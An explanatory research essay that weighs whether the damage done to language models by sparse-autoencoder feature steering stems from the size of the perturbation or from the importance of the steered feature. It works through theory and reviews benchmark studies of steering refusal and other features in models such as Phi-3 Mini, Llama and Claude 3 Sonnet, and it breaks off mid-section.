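# Damage from feature steering: perturbation size or feature importance

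## Feature steering and the two explanations of its damage

Feature steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A feature is roughly a direction in the model's activations associated with some topic or behaviour, and steering adds more of that direction as the model processes text. For example, adding more of a refusal feature makes the model refuse more requests, while a philosophy feature makes it bring philosophy into answers on unrelated subjects.

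Steering often makes the model worse at other things too. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Its scores fell on tests of factual recall and reasoning, although the researchers found no case where the steered model refused a test question. They wrote that the reason for the drop was unclear.

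One explanation is that any large enough change to a model's activations does harm, whatever its direction, so the choice of feature matters little. The other is that the harm depends on how much unrelated tasks rely on what the steering changed. The remedy is a smaller change under the first explanation and a different feature under the second. Telling the two apart is hard, partly because "size" and "importance" each cover several quantities that don't always vary together in practice.

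### The residual stream and its features

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

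Single dimensions rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a more readable description. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

Each dictionary entry is a feature. The number zᵢ is the feature's activation on this token, which is zero for nearly all features. The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, the direction it contributes to the residual stream when active. The constant b is the same for every token, and the error e is the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. O'Brien and colleagues' SAE for Phi-3 Mini has 24,576 features, eight for every dimension of the residual stream, and 32 of these features are active on each token. Templeton and colleagues (2026, first released in 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features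 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they could steer the model in ways that matched their interpretations of the features.

When there are many more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so pushing along one also pushes to some extent along others.

### Three interventions

Steering adds a vector δ, the perturbation, to h. The length of δ, written ‖δ‖, is the perturbation size. Common steering methods differ in how δ depends on the feature's natural activation z, which is how strongly the feature fires on a text without steering.

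The simplest method adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction:

δ = αd

The number α is the steering coefficient. The perturbation is the same on every token where the method applies it, whatever the text.

Clamping sets the feature's activation to a chosen value c:

δ = (c − z)d

To clamp a feature, O'Brien and colleagues encode h, overwrite the feature's entry in the list with c, decode the edited list and pass the result to the next layer. This changes one term of the sum from zd to cd. The rest of h is unchanged only if the experimenter adds the error e back, as they do in their main experiments. Otherwise the perturbation includes an extra −e, which is unrelated to the feature and would be present even if c equaled z. Any damage measured without adding e back is therefore partly due to the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

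Multiplying scales the feature's natural activation by a factor k:

δ = (k − 1)zd

Where the feature is inactive, z is zero, so the perturbation is zero too. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) applies a version of this to a vision model. It multiplies all the active features by a common factor, decodes them, and subtracts the reconstruction from the original features, which cancels the constant b. It then rescales the vector to its original length.

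The same nominal strength can therefore mean quite different pushes. With a decoder direction of length one, the perturbation along it is:

| Natural activation | Add 10 | Clamp to 10 | Multiply by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 5 | +10 | +5 | +10 |
| 20 | +10 | −10 | +40 |

A clamp meant to amplify a feature suppresses it on the texts where it fires hardest, as the −10 in the clamping column shows. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used the additive method to avoid this, because averaging over contexts where the push changes sign would make a feature look more erratic than it is.

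Clamping to zero and multiplying by zero both give δ = −zd, which is ablation, the removal of a feature's contribution. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write steering, removal and replacement by a typical value r (a perturbation of (r − z)d) as one family of edits. Ablation and addition are perturbations along the same line, in opposite directions and usually of very different sizes, but researchers often use ablation to measure importance and addition to measure damage, as though they were different kinds of operation.

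On a task unrelated to the steered behaviour, the feature will be inactive on most tokens. On those tokens, adding 10 and clamping to 10 both set its activation to 10, while multiplying leaves it at zero. So if multiplying a feature changes a model's score on a task, the feature must have been active somewhere in that task's text.

### Quantities that go by the name of magnitude

The experimenter sets the coefficient α, and the perturbation size is |α| times the length of the decoder direction d. The size therefore equals |α| only if d has length one. Some researchers, including Guo and colleagues, rescale their directions to length one for this reason. Guo and colleagues also multiply each activation by the direction's old length, so that activations and perturbations share a unit.

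The size of a perturbation is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the residual stream. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that in a Qwen model, the stream has an average length of about 1,577 over the prompt tokens and about 840 over the tokens the model writes. A push of length 1,000 is thus 63% of the stream's length on the prompt and 119% on the completion. Even in one model at one layer, the same coefficient can be a moderate intervention or one that outweighs everything the model had computed up to that point, and comparisons across layers or models are less reliable still.

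Relative size can mean either ‖δ‖ divided by ‖h‖ or the length of the steered vector divided by that of the original, and the two measures give different numbers. For example, if δ is at right angles to h and 63% as long, the steered vector is only 18% longer than h, by Pythagoras.

A feature's natural activation depends on the feature and the text, and the experimenter doesn't choose it. Under clamping and multiplying, it affects the size of the perturbation, so a feature that fires strongly gets a larger push from the same k. If strongly firing features do more damage, the cause could be the size of the push or the prominence of the feature, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

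The last sense of "magnitude" is the size of the resulting change in the model's output. Duan measures it as the average length of the change in the logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. His statistical controls keep it separate from both the intervention value and the natural activation. This separation matters because output change is an effect of steering. If "magnitude" means output change, the claim that it predicts damage is nearly circular, since the damage is itself a change in the model's answers.

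Guo and colleagues give an example in which a larger edit had a smaller effect. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing one SAE feature raised this to 0.403. Removing another, which a statistical method had ranked as the most relevant to the task, hardly changed the probability, although that edit was four times larger. They picked the example after seeing their aggregate results, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

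### Quantities that go by the name of importance

Suppose L is the model's loss on some task, for instance its average surprise at the correct answers. The most direct measure of a feature's importance to the task is the loss on removal:

L(h − zd) − L(h)

The second measure is the slope, the rate at which the loss changes when the activation moves a small step along the feature's direction d. The slope is the dot product g·d, where g is the gradient of the loss (the vector of its rates of change in every dimension). The third measure, attribution, multiplies the natural activation by the slope to estimate what the feature contributes, without removing features one at a time.

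These measures disagree most on silent features. If a feature never fires on arithmetic problems, removing it has no effect there and its attribution is zero, but its slope can have any value. The later layers may be very sensitive to the feature's direction but never receive it during arithmetic unless steering adds it.

A finding such as "this feature plays no part in arithmetic, yet steering it ruins arithmetic" counts against the importance explanation if importance means loss on removal, but is consistent with it if importance means slope. Researchers therefore have to choose one meaning before they run an experiment to test the explanation.

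### What each explanation predicts

If size alone matters, perturbations of equal size do equal damage on a given task, whether they follow a feature's direction or a random direction that corresponds to no feature. Damage may rise faster with size on some tasks than on others. Any differences between features steered at equal coefficients should vanish once the comparison accounts for the lengths of their directions and for natural activation.

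If damage depends on feature importance, steering different features with perturbations of equal size should do unequal damage. The ranking of features by damage should also differ between tasks, such as arithmetic and questions about law, because the tasks use different features.

The condition about order is needed because a model might have directions that are harmful to push along whatever task it is doing, perhaps because the later layers amplify them strongly. Features would then do different amounts of damage at equal perturbation size, so the pure size explanation would fail. But their ranking would be the same on every task, and it would be odd to say that the tasks rely on the features. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) lean towards a view like this in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, where they argue that the sensitivity of a direction comes mainly from the computation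 in the layers above it and much less from the behaviour that the loss measures. In one check they replaced a loss built on a single target word with one built on several words for and against the behaviour, and the most sensitive directions stayed partly aligned (an average cosine of 0.61, where 1 is complete agreement). The check covered one model at one layer, and both losses measured the same behaviour, so it is weak evidence that arithmetic and law would share their sensitive directions.

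### How the loss changes under a perturbation

For a perturbation that is not too large, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slope itself changes as the activation moves. Now write δ = su, with s for the perturbation size and u for a direction of length one. The change in loss becomes:

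ΔL ≈ s(g·u) + ½ s²(uᵀHu)

The first term is size times slope. The second is half of size squared times the curvature along u. (When steering acts on many tokens at once, h and δ stand for all those positions together and the formula keeps its form.)

Every term depends on direction as well as size, so the pure size explanation holds only if direction makes no difference to the products with g and H. This requires H to curve equally in all directions and the slope to be negligible, since reversing u reverses the sign of g·u. Azizi and colleagues found the curvature very uneven, with a ratio between its largest and smallest values of 50 to 3,727 across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, though their loss measured the intended behaviour and not an unrelated task.

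The importance explanation also needs an extra condition to account for the damage. Suppose a task depends on a feature in the ordinary sense, meaning that the feature is active and removing it raises the loss. If the first-order term dominates, the slope is negative, so amplifying the feature should lower the loss. Amplification does harm only if the perturbation is large enough for the curvature term to take over, or if the task does better without the feature.

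In a simple special case of overshoot, the feature is already near its best value for the task, so the slope of the loss is close to zero. Removing the feature then raises the loss by about ½z²κ, and amplifying it raises the loss by about ½α²κ, where z is the feature's natural activation, α is the steering coefficient, and κ is the curvature of the loss along the feature's unit-length direction. The damage from ablation would predict the damage from steering, but only after correcting for natural activation. With z = 3 and α = 30, steering would do a hundred times as much damage as removal, if the approximation held that far.

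Guo and colleagues compared the slope with the measured effect of steering on a model's answers for pushes of different lengths. When the push was as long as the feature's maximum observed activation, the slope had the right sign for nearly all pairs of task and feature. At five times that length, the measured effect per unit of push differed from the slope by more than half for most pairs. The first-order term is therefore unreliable for strong steering, and adding the second-order term is not guaranteed to correct it.

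Size and slope multiply, so neither causes the damage alone. An experiment can measure how much of the variation in damage each one explains, but the answer depends on how much each one varies in that experiment. If a researcher tries sizes from 1 to 100 on features whose slopes differ by a factor of three, size will account for nearly all of the variation. If the researcher holds size fixed and uses the same features, slope will account for all of the variation in the first-order term. Both results would be correct, so a claim that "size explains most of the damage" is hard to interpret without the range of sizes and the choice of features.

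The choice of damage measure matters as well. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure how far steering moves the model's predicted distribution away from the unsteered one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. This divergence is zero with no steering and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero and the expansion starts with the second-order term:

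KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

G is a matrix computed from the layers between the intervention and the output. Direction still matters, because G weights directions very unevenly in the models they tested. But on this measure no feature can have a helpful side effect, and the result does not depend on importance in the sense of slope. They also define off-target distortion, which is the same divergence computed only over tokens unrelated to the steered concept. Steering can lower a task's loss while raising the divergence, so an experiment that measures loss and one that measures divergence could rank the same features differently without either being wrong.

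### A random direction in 2,304 dimensions

A natural test of the size explanation is to compare the damage from steering along a feature with the damage from steering along a random direction by the same length. The expansion roughly predicts the result.

Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. For any direction in this space, the squares of its cosines with 2,304 perpendicular axes add up to one. If one of these axes points along the gradient, a random direction's squared cosine with it is 1/2,304 on average, so a typical cosine is 1/48. A random direction is therefore nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and its first-order effect is about a fiftieth of what the same push would do along the gradient. This effect is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so it averages out over many random directions, leaving only the effect of curvature.

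Some invented numbers show how this plays out. Let the gradient have length 0.02, let the curvature be 0.001 in every direction, and let the feature have a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient, so that its slope is 24 times that of a typical random direction. The rise in loss for a random direction with a slightly unfavourable slope, next to that for the feature, is:

| Perturbation size | Feature | Random direction | Ratio |
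|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.003 | about 8 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.21 | about 2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

A comparison made only at large sizes can hide a real difference in slope, because the slope term grows in proportion to size and the curvature term grows with its square. For the same model, the damage at size 2 indicates that the feature matters, but at size 100 the two directions do almost the same damage, which could suggest that any large push is harmful.

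The result in this example depends heavily on the curvature being even. Suppose the same total curvature were concentrated in one direction and zero elsewhere. Random directions would still show the same damage on average, because their average reflects the average curvature over all dimensions, but a feature along the curved direction would do 2,304 times as much second-order damage. Random directions are therefore a good guide to the damage from an arbitrary push, but a poor guide to the damage from a push along a direction the model uses. A gap between the two could come from slope, curvature or both.

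### Candidates that are neither pure size nor importance

Ordinary text produces only some of the possible activation vectors, and the later layers have only had to process those. Steering may do harm by moving the activation out of this normal range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this idea into a model of steering in which a validity factor between 0 and 1 falls as the steering gets stronger, and capability falls with it. This cause of the damage is an assumption of the model, so a good fit to its curves would not by itself confirm it.

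*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector will almost surely produce activations that no prompt could have produced. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it holds even for a push of a millionth of the stream's length, which does no noticeable harm. Being outside the set of natural activations therefore cannot cause the damage, though distance from that set might. Guo and colleagues report that nearly the whole length of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the activations they had observed, but almost any vector would lie mostly outside that span. Each of their groups held at most eleven prompts, and eleven points span at most ten dimensions of a space that has hundreds or thousands.

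A feature's normal activation range predicts damage differently from the size of the push alone. A push of 40 may be harmless for a feature that reaches an activation of 60 on ordinary text but damaging for one that never exceeds 5. Damage would then depend on the size of the push relative to how much the model's activations normally vary in that direction, even if no task relied on either feature.

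Damage may also have a threshold. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations sit in separate basins, that successive layers pull a slightly displaced activation back towards its basin, and that steering works by moving the activation across the boundary into another basin. If so, damage would stay low at first and then rise abruptly, at a distance that depends on where the nearest boundary lies. Slope and curvature at the starting point would do little to predict the rise.

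Overlap between features may also explain the damage. If two decoder directions of length one have a cosine of 0.4, adding 10 of one also shifts the residual stream by 4 along the other. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measure a feature's neighbour density, the average cosine between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest ones. In most of their tests on refusal, features with higher neighbour density needed smaller coefficients to produce a fixed rise in refusals, which they attribute to neighbouring features adding to the effect. They left side effects for later work, but steering could plausibly damage other tasks in the same way if those tasks use the neighbouring features.

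Overlap can explain where a slope comes from without adding a new term to the expansion, because a gradient that points along a feature's neighbours also has a component along the feature itself. Overlap also affects how to interpret ablation results. Ablating the steered feature on a task where it is inactive would change nothing, even if the task relies heavily on a neighbouring feature. Decoder directions may not identify all of a feature's neighbours. In Duan's first-order approximation, a later feature changes by α times the dot product of d with that feature's gradient, so two features could look well separated at the steered layer and still interfere in later layers.

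*Angular Steering* (2025) may provide an example. The method rotates the activation within a plane, and the models kept their benchmark accuracy at most angles. In one range of angles, accuracy fell on all the benchmarks together. The paper attributes this to a competing feature in the steering plane and considers smaller models more prone to the problem. It infers the competing feature from the pattern of scores, but a direction along which the later layers are fragile for every task would produce much the same pattern.

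## What benchmark tests of steered models show

The usual way to detect damage is to give a model the same standard test with and without steering. O'Brien and colleagues ran three such tests on Phi-3 Mini. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, which the model works through in writing. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and in their version the model marks statements as true or false.

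To find a feature to steer, they asked Phi-3 Mini how to make a Molotov cocktail and noted the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each one to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the feature that raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most. The table gives the benchmark scores, in percent, for this main feature and for the runner-up:

| Setting | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
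|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| SAE reconstruction, no steering | 66.5 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Main feature at 10 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Main feature at 12 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Runner-up at 12 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| Both at 6 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 81.7 |
| Both at 12 | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |

The SAE's imperfect reconstruction cannot account for these losses. Passing the reconstruction to the next layer without steering lowered the MMLU score by two points and slightly raised the other two scores.

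### How damage grows with strength

Clamping the main feature to 10 lowered MMLU accuracy by 10 points, and raising the clamp to 12 lowered it by another 23. On GSM8K, the same two steps lowered accuracy by 13 points and then another 34. On both tests, the clamp of 12 did more than three times the damage of the clamp of 10, whereas it would have done only 1.44 times as much if damage grew with the square of the perturbation's size. This doesn't refute the second-order expansion, because accuracy need not follow the loss. A multiple-choice answer only becomes wrong once another option becomes more likely than the right one, so a steady rise in loss can produce a sudden drop in accuracy.

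Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, covers more features and a wider range of strengths, with 29 features added one at a time at nine steering factors between −20 and 20. Most of the features concern discrimination, politics or neutrality, but a few concern other topics, such as Asian food. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed reasonably high between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Durmus (2024), in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, reports a similar range on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge.

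This is the best evidence for the size explanation among the benchmark studies, because features with very different meanings became harmful at about the same steering factor. How strong the evidence is depends on the factor's unit, which the study does not define. If a factor of 5 is a push of the same length for every feature, the size explanation predicts this shared limit. But if the factor is a multiple of each feature's usual activation, the pushes had different lengths, and the shared limit would suggest that damage depends on how far steering takes a feature beyond its normal range.

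The limits may also differ more than they appear to. If the nine factors were evenly spaced, they would be five apart, so a feature that becomes harmful at 6 would be hard to distinguish from one that becomes harmful at 9. The accuracy estimates are noisy too, because they rest on ten sampled answers per question.

Accuracy fell both when features were amplified and when they were suppressed. This fits the curvature of the loss, or a threshold that the activation can cross in either direction, better than it fits the slope of the loss. If the slope were the main cause, suppressing a feature should help wherever amplifying it hurts.

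### Damage without the intended behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues found that refusals did not explain Phi-3 Mini's lower benchmark scores, but other behaviours that steering is meant to produce could interfere with correct answers. For example, a model that tries to be funny might do worse on exams whether steering or another method makes it do so.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested this by comparing steering with plain instructions. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description such as "be funny" into a set of edits. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, picks the SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each. The researchers tried 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, three per subject, and had the models reason in writing before answering.

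When the prompt asked for the behaviour, Llama 8B answered 66% of the questions correctly and Llama 70B 87%, about the same as with no request. With Auto Steer, accuracy was 46% and 73%. Auto Steer also produced more of the requested behaviour than the prompt did, but stronger behaviour did not always come with lower accuracy. On Llama 8B, using the prompt and Auto Steer together produced the most behaviour, and accuracy was 53%, higher than with Auto Steer alone.

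Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from how steering changes activations, not from the behaviours themselves. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the damage depends on the size of the change or the importance of the steered features, because steering involves choosing both a size and a set of features.

### Lost knowledge and lost answers

Steering can lower a model's score by damaging its stored knowledge or its ability to report answers correctly. At least some of the damage is to reporting. O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered Phi-3 Mini chose option C on MMLU far more often than any other option, although the correct answers are spread about evenly over the four letters.

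If the steered model answered C regardless of the question three-quarters of the time, and otherwise did as well as the unsteered model, its accuracy would be about 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 68.8%, or 36%, which is the score at a clamp of 12. So the MMLU result is compatible with no loss of knowledge on the remaining questions, though it doesn't show that this is what happened. The drift to C can't explain the drop on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice.

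Steered models can score well below random guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped one feature of Llama 3.1 8B to a value of 8, accuracy was 1.7% on MMLU and zero on TruthfulQA. Random guessing would give about 25% on MMLU, so the model must mostly have failed to produce a valid answer. Sprejer and colleagues also counted responses without the required answer tag as wrong.

They also had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of each response from 1 to 5. Under Auto Steer, the average fell from about 4.6 to 2.2 on Llama 8B and from 4.9 to 3.9 on Llama 70B. Less coherent responses were less often correct (a correlation of about 0.3 on both models), and they take this as evidence that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. However, incoherent responses often lacked the answer tag and were automatically marked wrong, so the scoring rule creates part of the correlation.

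If steering mainly disrupts the step that turns a conclusion into a letter, the effect would extend to multiple-choice questions in every subject. The importance explanation would then depend on the feature's role in that step rather than its role in law or chemistry.

A preference for the letter C has no obvious connection with refusal, but other errors reflect the content of the steered feature. In an example from Durmus, Claude 3 Sonnet was steered at a factor of 12 with a feature for awareness of gender bias. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, it talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching. With the philosophy feature amplified, Phi-3 Mini attributed the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to the "artist and philosopher Alan Turing". In these cases the feature's content seems to crowd out the task.

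### Different features at the same clamp

O'Brien and colleagues also compared features clamped to the same value. They don't report perturbation sizes, but their training settings normalise the SAE's decoder directions, presumably to length one, so the perturbations should be about the same size for features that are inactive on most of a benchmark's text.

At 12, however, steering the main refusal feature did much more damage on GSM8K and MMLU than steering the runner-up. It lowered the GSM8K score by 47 points, compared with 6 for the runner-up, and the MMLU score by 33 points, compared with 11. The losses on TruthfulQA were nearly the same, at 11 and 10 points.

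Natural activation is unlikely to explain the gap, even though a clamp gives a smaller push to a feature that is already active. Clamping the runner-up at 12 did less damage to GSM8K than clamping the main feature at 10. For size alone to explain this, the runner-up's typical push would have to be below 10, which means it would already be active at more than 2 on typical tokens of a maths problem. That would be surprising for a feature that promotes refusal, because few of the SAE's features are active on any given token.

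Steering the philosophy feature could cause larger losses than steering the main refusal feature. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the damage is a general limitation of their steering method, not specific to safety. The comparison supports that conclusion, but the choice of feature still matters because the two features did unequal damage.

In both comparisons, though, one direction might just be more harmful than the other on every task. Better evidence for the importance explanation comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where the same researchers trained SAEs in the same way and steered two refusal features over a range of clamps. The first column of scores is the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused on Wild Guard, a test set of harmful and harmless requests:

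| Setting | Refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 38.9 |
| Feature 28305 at 2.0 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
| Feature 28305 at 2.5 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |

For the same gain in refusals, steering feature 28305 lowered the GSM8K score much less. Part of that advantage comes from its smaller clamp, but at an equal clamp of 2.5 it still scored higher on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, though three points lower on MMLU. The MMLU gap is unlikely to be sampling noise, since the test has about 14,000 questions, and feature 28305 scored lower at every clamp from 1 to 3.

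So which feature does more harm depends on the test, as the importance explanation predicts. I would not call this decisive, because the comparison covers only one pair of features and the tests differ in answer format as well as subject.

Steering feature 22992 seems to stop the model from giving valid true-or-false answers. At a clamp of 4, the model scored 0.2% on TruthfulQA with this feature and 53.5% with feature 28305. By that clamp value, feature 22992 also hurt MMLU performance more than feature 28305 did.

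Sprejer and colleagues also found large differences between behaviours. On Llama 8B, accuracy under Auto Steer ranged from 24.7% for "educational" to about 61% for "concise", "diplomatic" and "persuasive". With 171 questions per behaviour, that gap is too wide to be due to chance. But Auto Steer chooses the features and their values separately for each behaviour, and the paper doesn't report the sizes of the edits. The "educational" edits may have been larger, or may have involved more important features. The researchers tested only the default strength, so their results don't show how accuracy varies with strength, which could help separate these explanations.

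### Side effects at harmless strengths

Features can also differ in their side effects at steering strengths that do not affect general accuracy. Anthropic found that, at strengths between −5 and 5, the feature for awareness of gender bias raised a measure of age bias by 13%, slightly more than its effect on gender bias. An anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 4 points.

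The anti-abortion feature does not appear to activate on text about immigration, so it may be one of the silent features for which loss on removal and slope give different results.

Durmus reports that prompts about abortion, like steering, shifted the answers on immigration, from 16% anti-immigration under a mildly pro-choice prompt to 51% under a mildly anti-abortion one. The two positions seem to be associated in the model, and that association alone may explain why steering along one also shifts the other.

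These results bear only indirectly on damage because they show changes in opinion, not losses of accuracy. On BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, steering with a neutrality feature lowered accuracy somewhat, while steering with a feature for presenting multiple perspectives left it about the same.

### Differences between subjects

O'Brien and colleagues found that steering Phi-3 Mini lowered its MMLU scores in all 57 subjects, with drops ranging from 5 points in college mathematics to 54 in high school world history.

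Much of this spread reflects where the subjects started. Phi-3 Mini scored 81% on world history without steering and only 35% on college mathematics, which is 10 points above guessing. A fairer comparison is the share of above-chance accuracy that steering removed:

| Subject | Before | After | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school world history | 81.4 | 27.0 | 96% |
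| Professional law | 49.2 | 26.0 | 96% |
| Marketing | 89.3 | 41.0 | 75% |
| College mathematics | 35.0 | 30.0 | 50% |
| Anatomy | 63.0 | 50.4 | 33% |

Professional law looks resilient in the raw figures, with a drop of 23 points, but it lost almost everything it had to lose. Anatomy kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. (The figure for college mathematics is unreliable, as it rests on 100 questions.)

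The refusal feature might matter more to history and law than to anatomy. Perturbation size could also explain the spread across subjects, because history and law questions in MMLU tend to come with long passages or case descriptions. Each prompt also contained five example questions, so steering acted on many more tokens in those subjects. A second breakdown by subject, for a different feature at the same clamp, would help distinguish the two explanations, because the importance explanation predicts that the ranking of subjects would change.

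Results with Auto Steer hint that the surrounding text affects the damage. On Llama 8B, "educational" steering gave 24.7% accuracy by itself and 50.9% when the prompt also asked for an educational answer. If Auto Steer made the same edits both times, adding a short instruction undid more than half of the damage.

### Multiplying instead of clamping

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the main refusal feature's natural activation instead of clamping it. At a factor of 100, Phi-3 Mini refused 33% of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", up from 22%. Its scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K hardly changed.

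The apparent lack of harm from an enormous amplification is consistent with both explanations, perturbation size and feature importance. Multiplying a silent feature leaves it at zero, so the experiment doesn't test what a push along that feature's direction would do.

Larger factors did cause damage. At a factor of 250, MMLU fell to 43.7% (the paper lists the same figure for GSM8K, which may be a copying error), and at 500 it fell to 1.8%. O'Brien and colleagues infer that the feature is present in the benchmark's text after all. A weak natural activation would explain the pattern. If the feature fired at 0.05 on some tokens, a factor of 100 would push by about 5 there and a factor of 250 by about 12, close to the clamp that did so much damage.

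This kind of SAE computes a value for every feature and then keeps only the 32 largest. The paper describes the multiplied quantity as the feature's "pre-activation", which could mean its value before that selection. If so, multiplying could lift a feature into the top 32 on tokens where the SAE would normally have discarded it, and damage at high factors would not prove that the feature was active without steering.

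TruthfulQA was much less sensitive than MMLU. At a factor of 1,000, the model still scored 62.6% on TruthfulQA but 0.3% on MMLU. If the feature had been clamped, this gap would suggest that the tasks differ in how much they depend on its direction. Because its activation was multiplied instead, the gap could also mean that the feature fires less on TruthfulQA's text, which would make the perturbation smaller.

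### Strength, feature and task

These benchmark studies do not separate the effects of steering strength, feature and task. Auto Steer changes the features and the strength together. Anthropic varied them separately, but its study does not define the unit of strength. O'Brien and colleagues come closest to applying equal perturbations along different directions, but they cannot confirm that the perturbations were equal without the features' natural activations. A clamp of 12 on Phi-3 Mini also cannot be compared with one of 2.5 on Llama without the length of the residual stream in each model.

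Another problem is that O'Brien and colleagues reported benchmark scores for only three of their 52 candidate features, all with unusually strong effects on the model's output. Two were the features that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts, and the third, the philosophy feature, reduced them the most. When each candidate was clamped to 12, Phi-3 Mini refused between 34% and 97% of unsafe prompts, compared with 58% without steering. For 39 of the 52, the refusal rate stayed within ten points of the unsteered rate. If perturbation size alone does the damage, those 39 features should lower benchmark scores just as much as the three that were reported.

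## What theory predicts as steering strength grows

The benchmark studies measured damage at only a few strengths. Theory can predict the whole curve of damage against strength if the model is simple enough to solve. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) builds such a model and compares its predictions with real transformers.

### A transformer reduced to one matrix

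In the theory, the vocabulary is divided into concepts of equal size that share no tokens. Lowercase letters might be one concept and capitals another. Each context (the text so far) contains tokens from a single concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of a different one.

The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention and no stack of layers. Training can set W and the vectors freely, and the theorems assume that it makes the model's probabilities exactly equal the frequencies in its training data.

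The steering vector v is a difference of means. It is the average vector of contexts that express the target concept, minus the average vector of contexts that don't. Steering replaces h with h + αv. Because W is linear and the fit is exact, the new probability of a token t after a context x has a closed form:

p_α(t|x) = p(t|x)·exp(αM(t)) / Σ p(t′|x)·exp(αM(t′))

The sum runs over all tokens t′. M(t), the token's log-odds, is the average of log p(t|x) over the contexts that express the concept, minus the same average over the other contexts. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(t)), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

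Strength enters this formula only through α. The direction determines M(t), and the task supplies p(t|x).

### Why a token can gain and then lose probability

Here is the formula applied to four tokens, with invented numbers, when the target concept is joy:

| Token | M | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 3 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 28.3% | 89.2% |
| happy | 2 | 4.9% | 29.3% | 68.9% | 10.8% |
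| table | 0 | 80.0% | 64.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| gloomy | −1 | 15.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

"Happy" belongs to the target concept, yet strong steering makes it less likely than moderate steering does. The derivative of the formula explains why:

dp_α(t|x)/dα = p_α(t|x)·(M(t) − M̄(α))

M̄(α) is the average log-odds under the steered probabilities. A token gains probability while its own log-odds are above this average. The average rises with α because probability moves to tokens with higher log-odds. Each token's probability therefore peaks when the average reaches its log-odds, except for the tokens with the highest log-odds, which keep gaining. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The peaks also depend on the context, so the best strength for one prompt may be too high for another.

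The target concept's total probability has no such peak. It follows an S-shaped curve:

F(α) = σ(r + ν(α))

Here σ is the logistic function, r is the log-odds of the concept without steering, and ν(α) accumulates the gap between the average M inside the concept and outside it. The gap is always positive, so F always rises. Another concept can fall throughout or rise before falling. If it contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds, its probability goes to zero at extreme strengths in either direction. (The paper's prose describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula and proof give zero.)

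A measure of the concept's presence could therefore keep improving while the model's output shrinks to one repeated word.

### Why the loss grows with the square of strength

For small α, the average rise in cross-entropy, the loss used in training, is:

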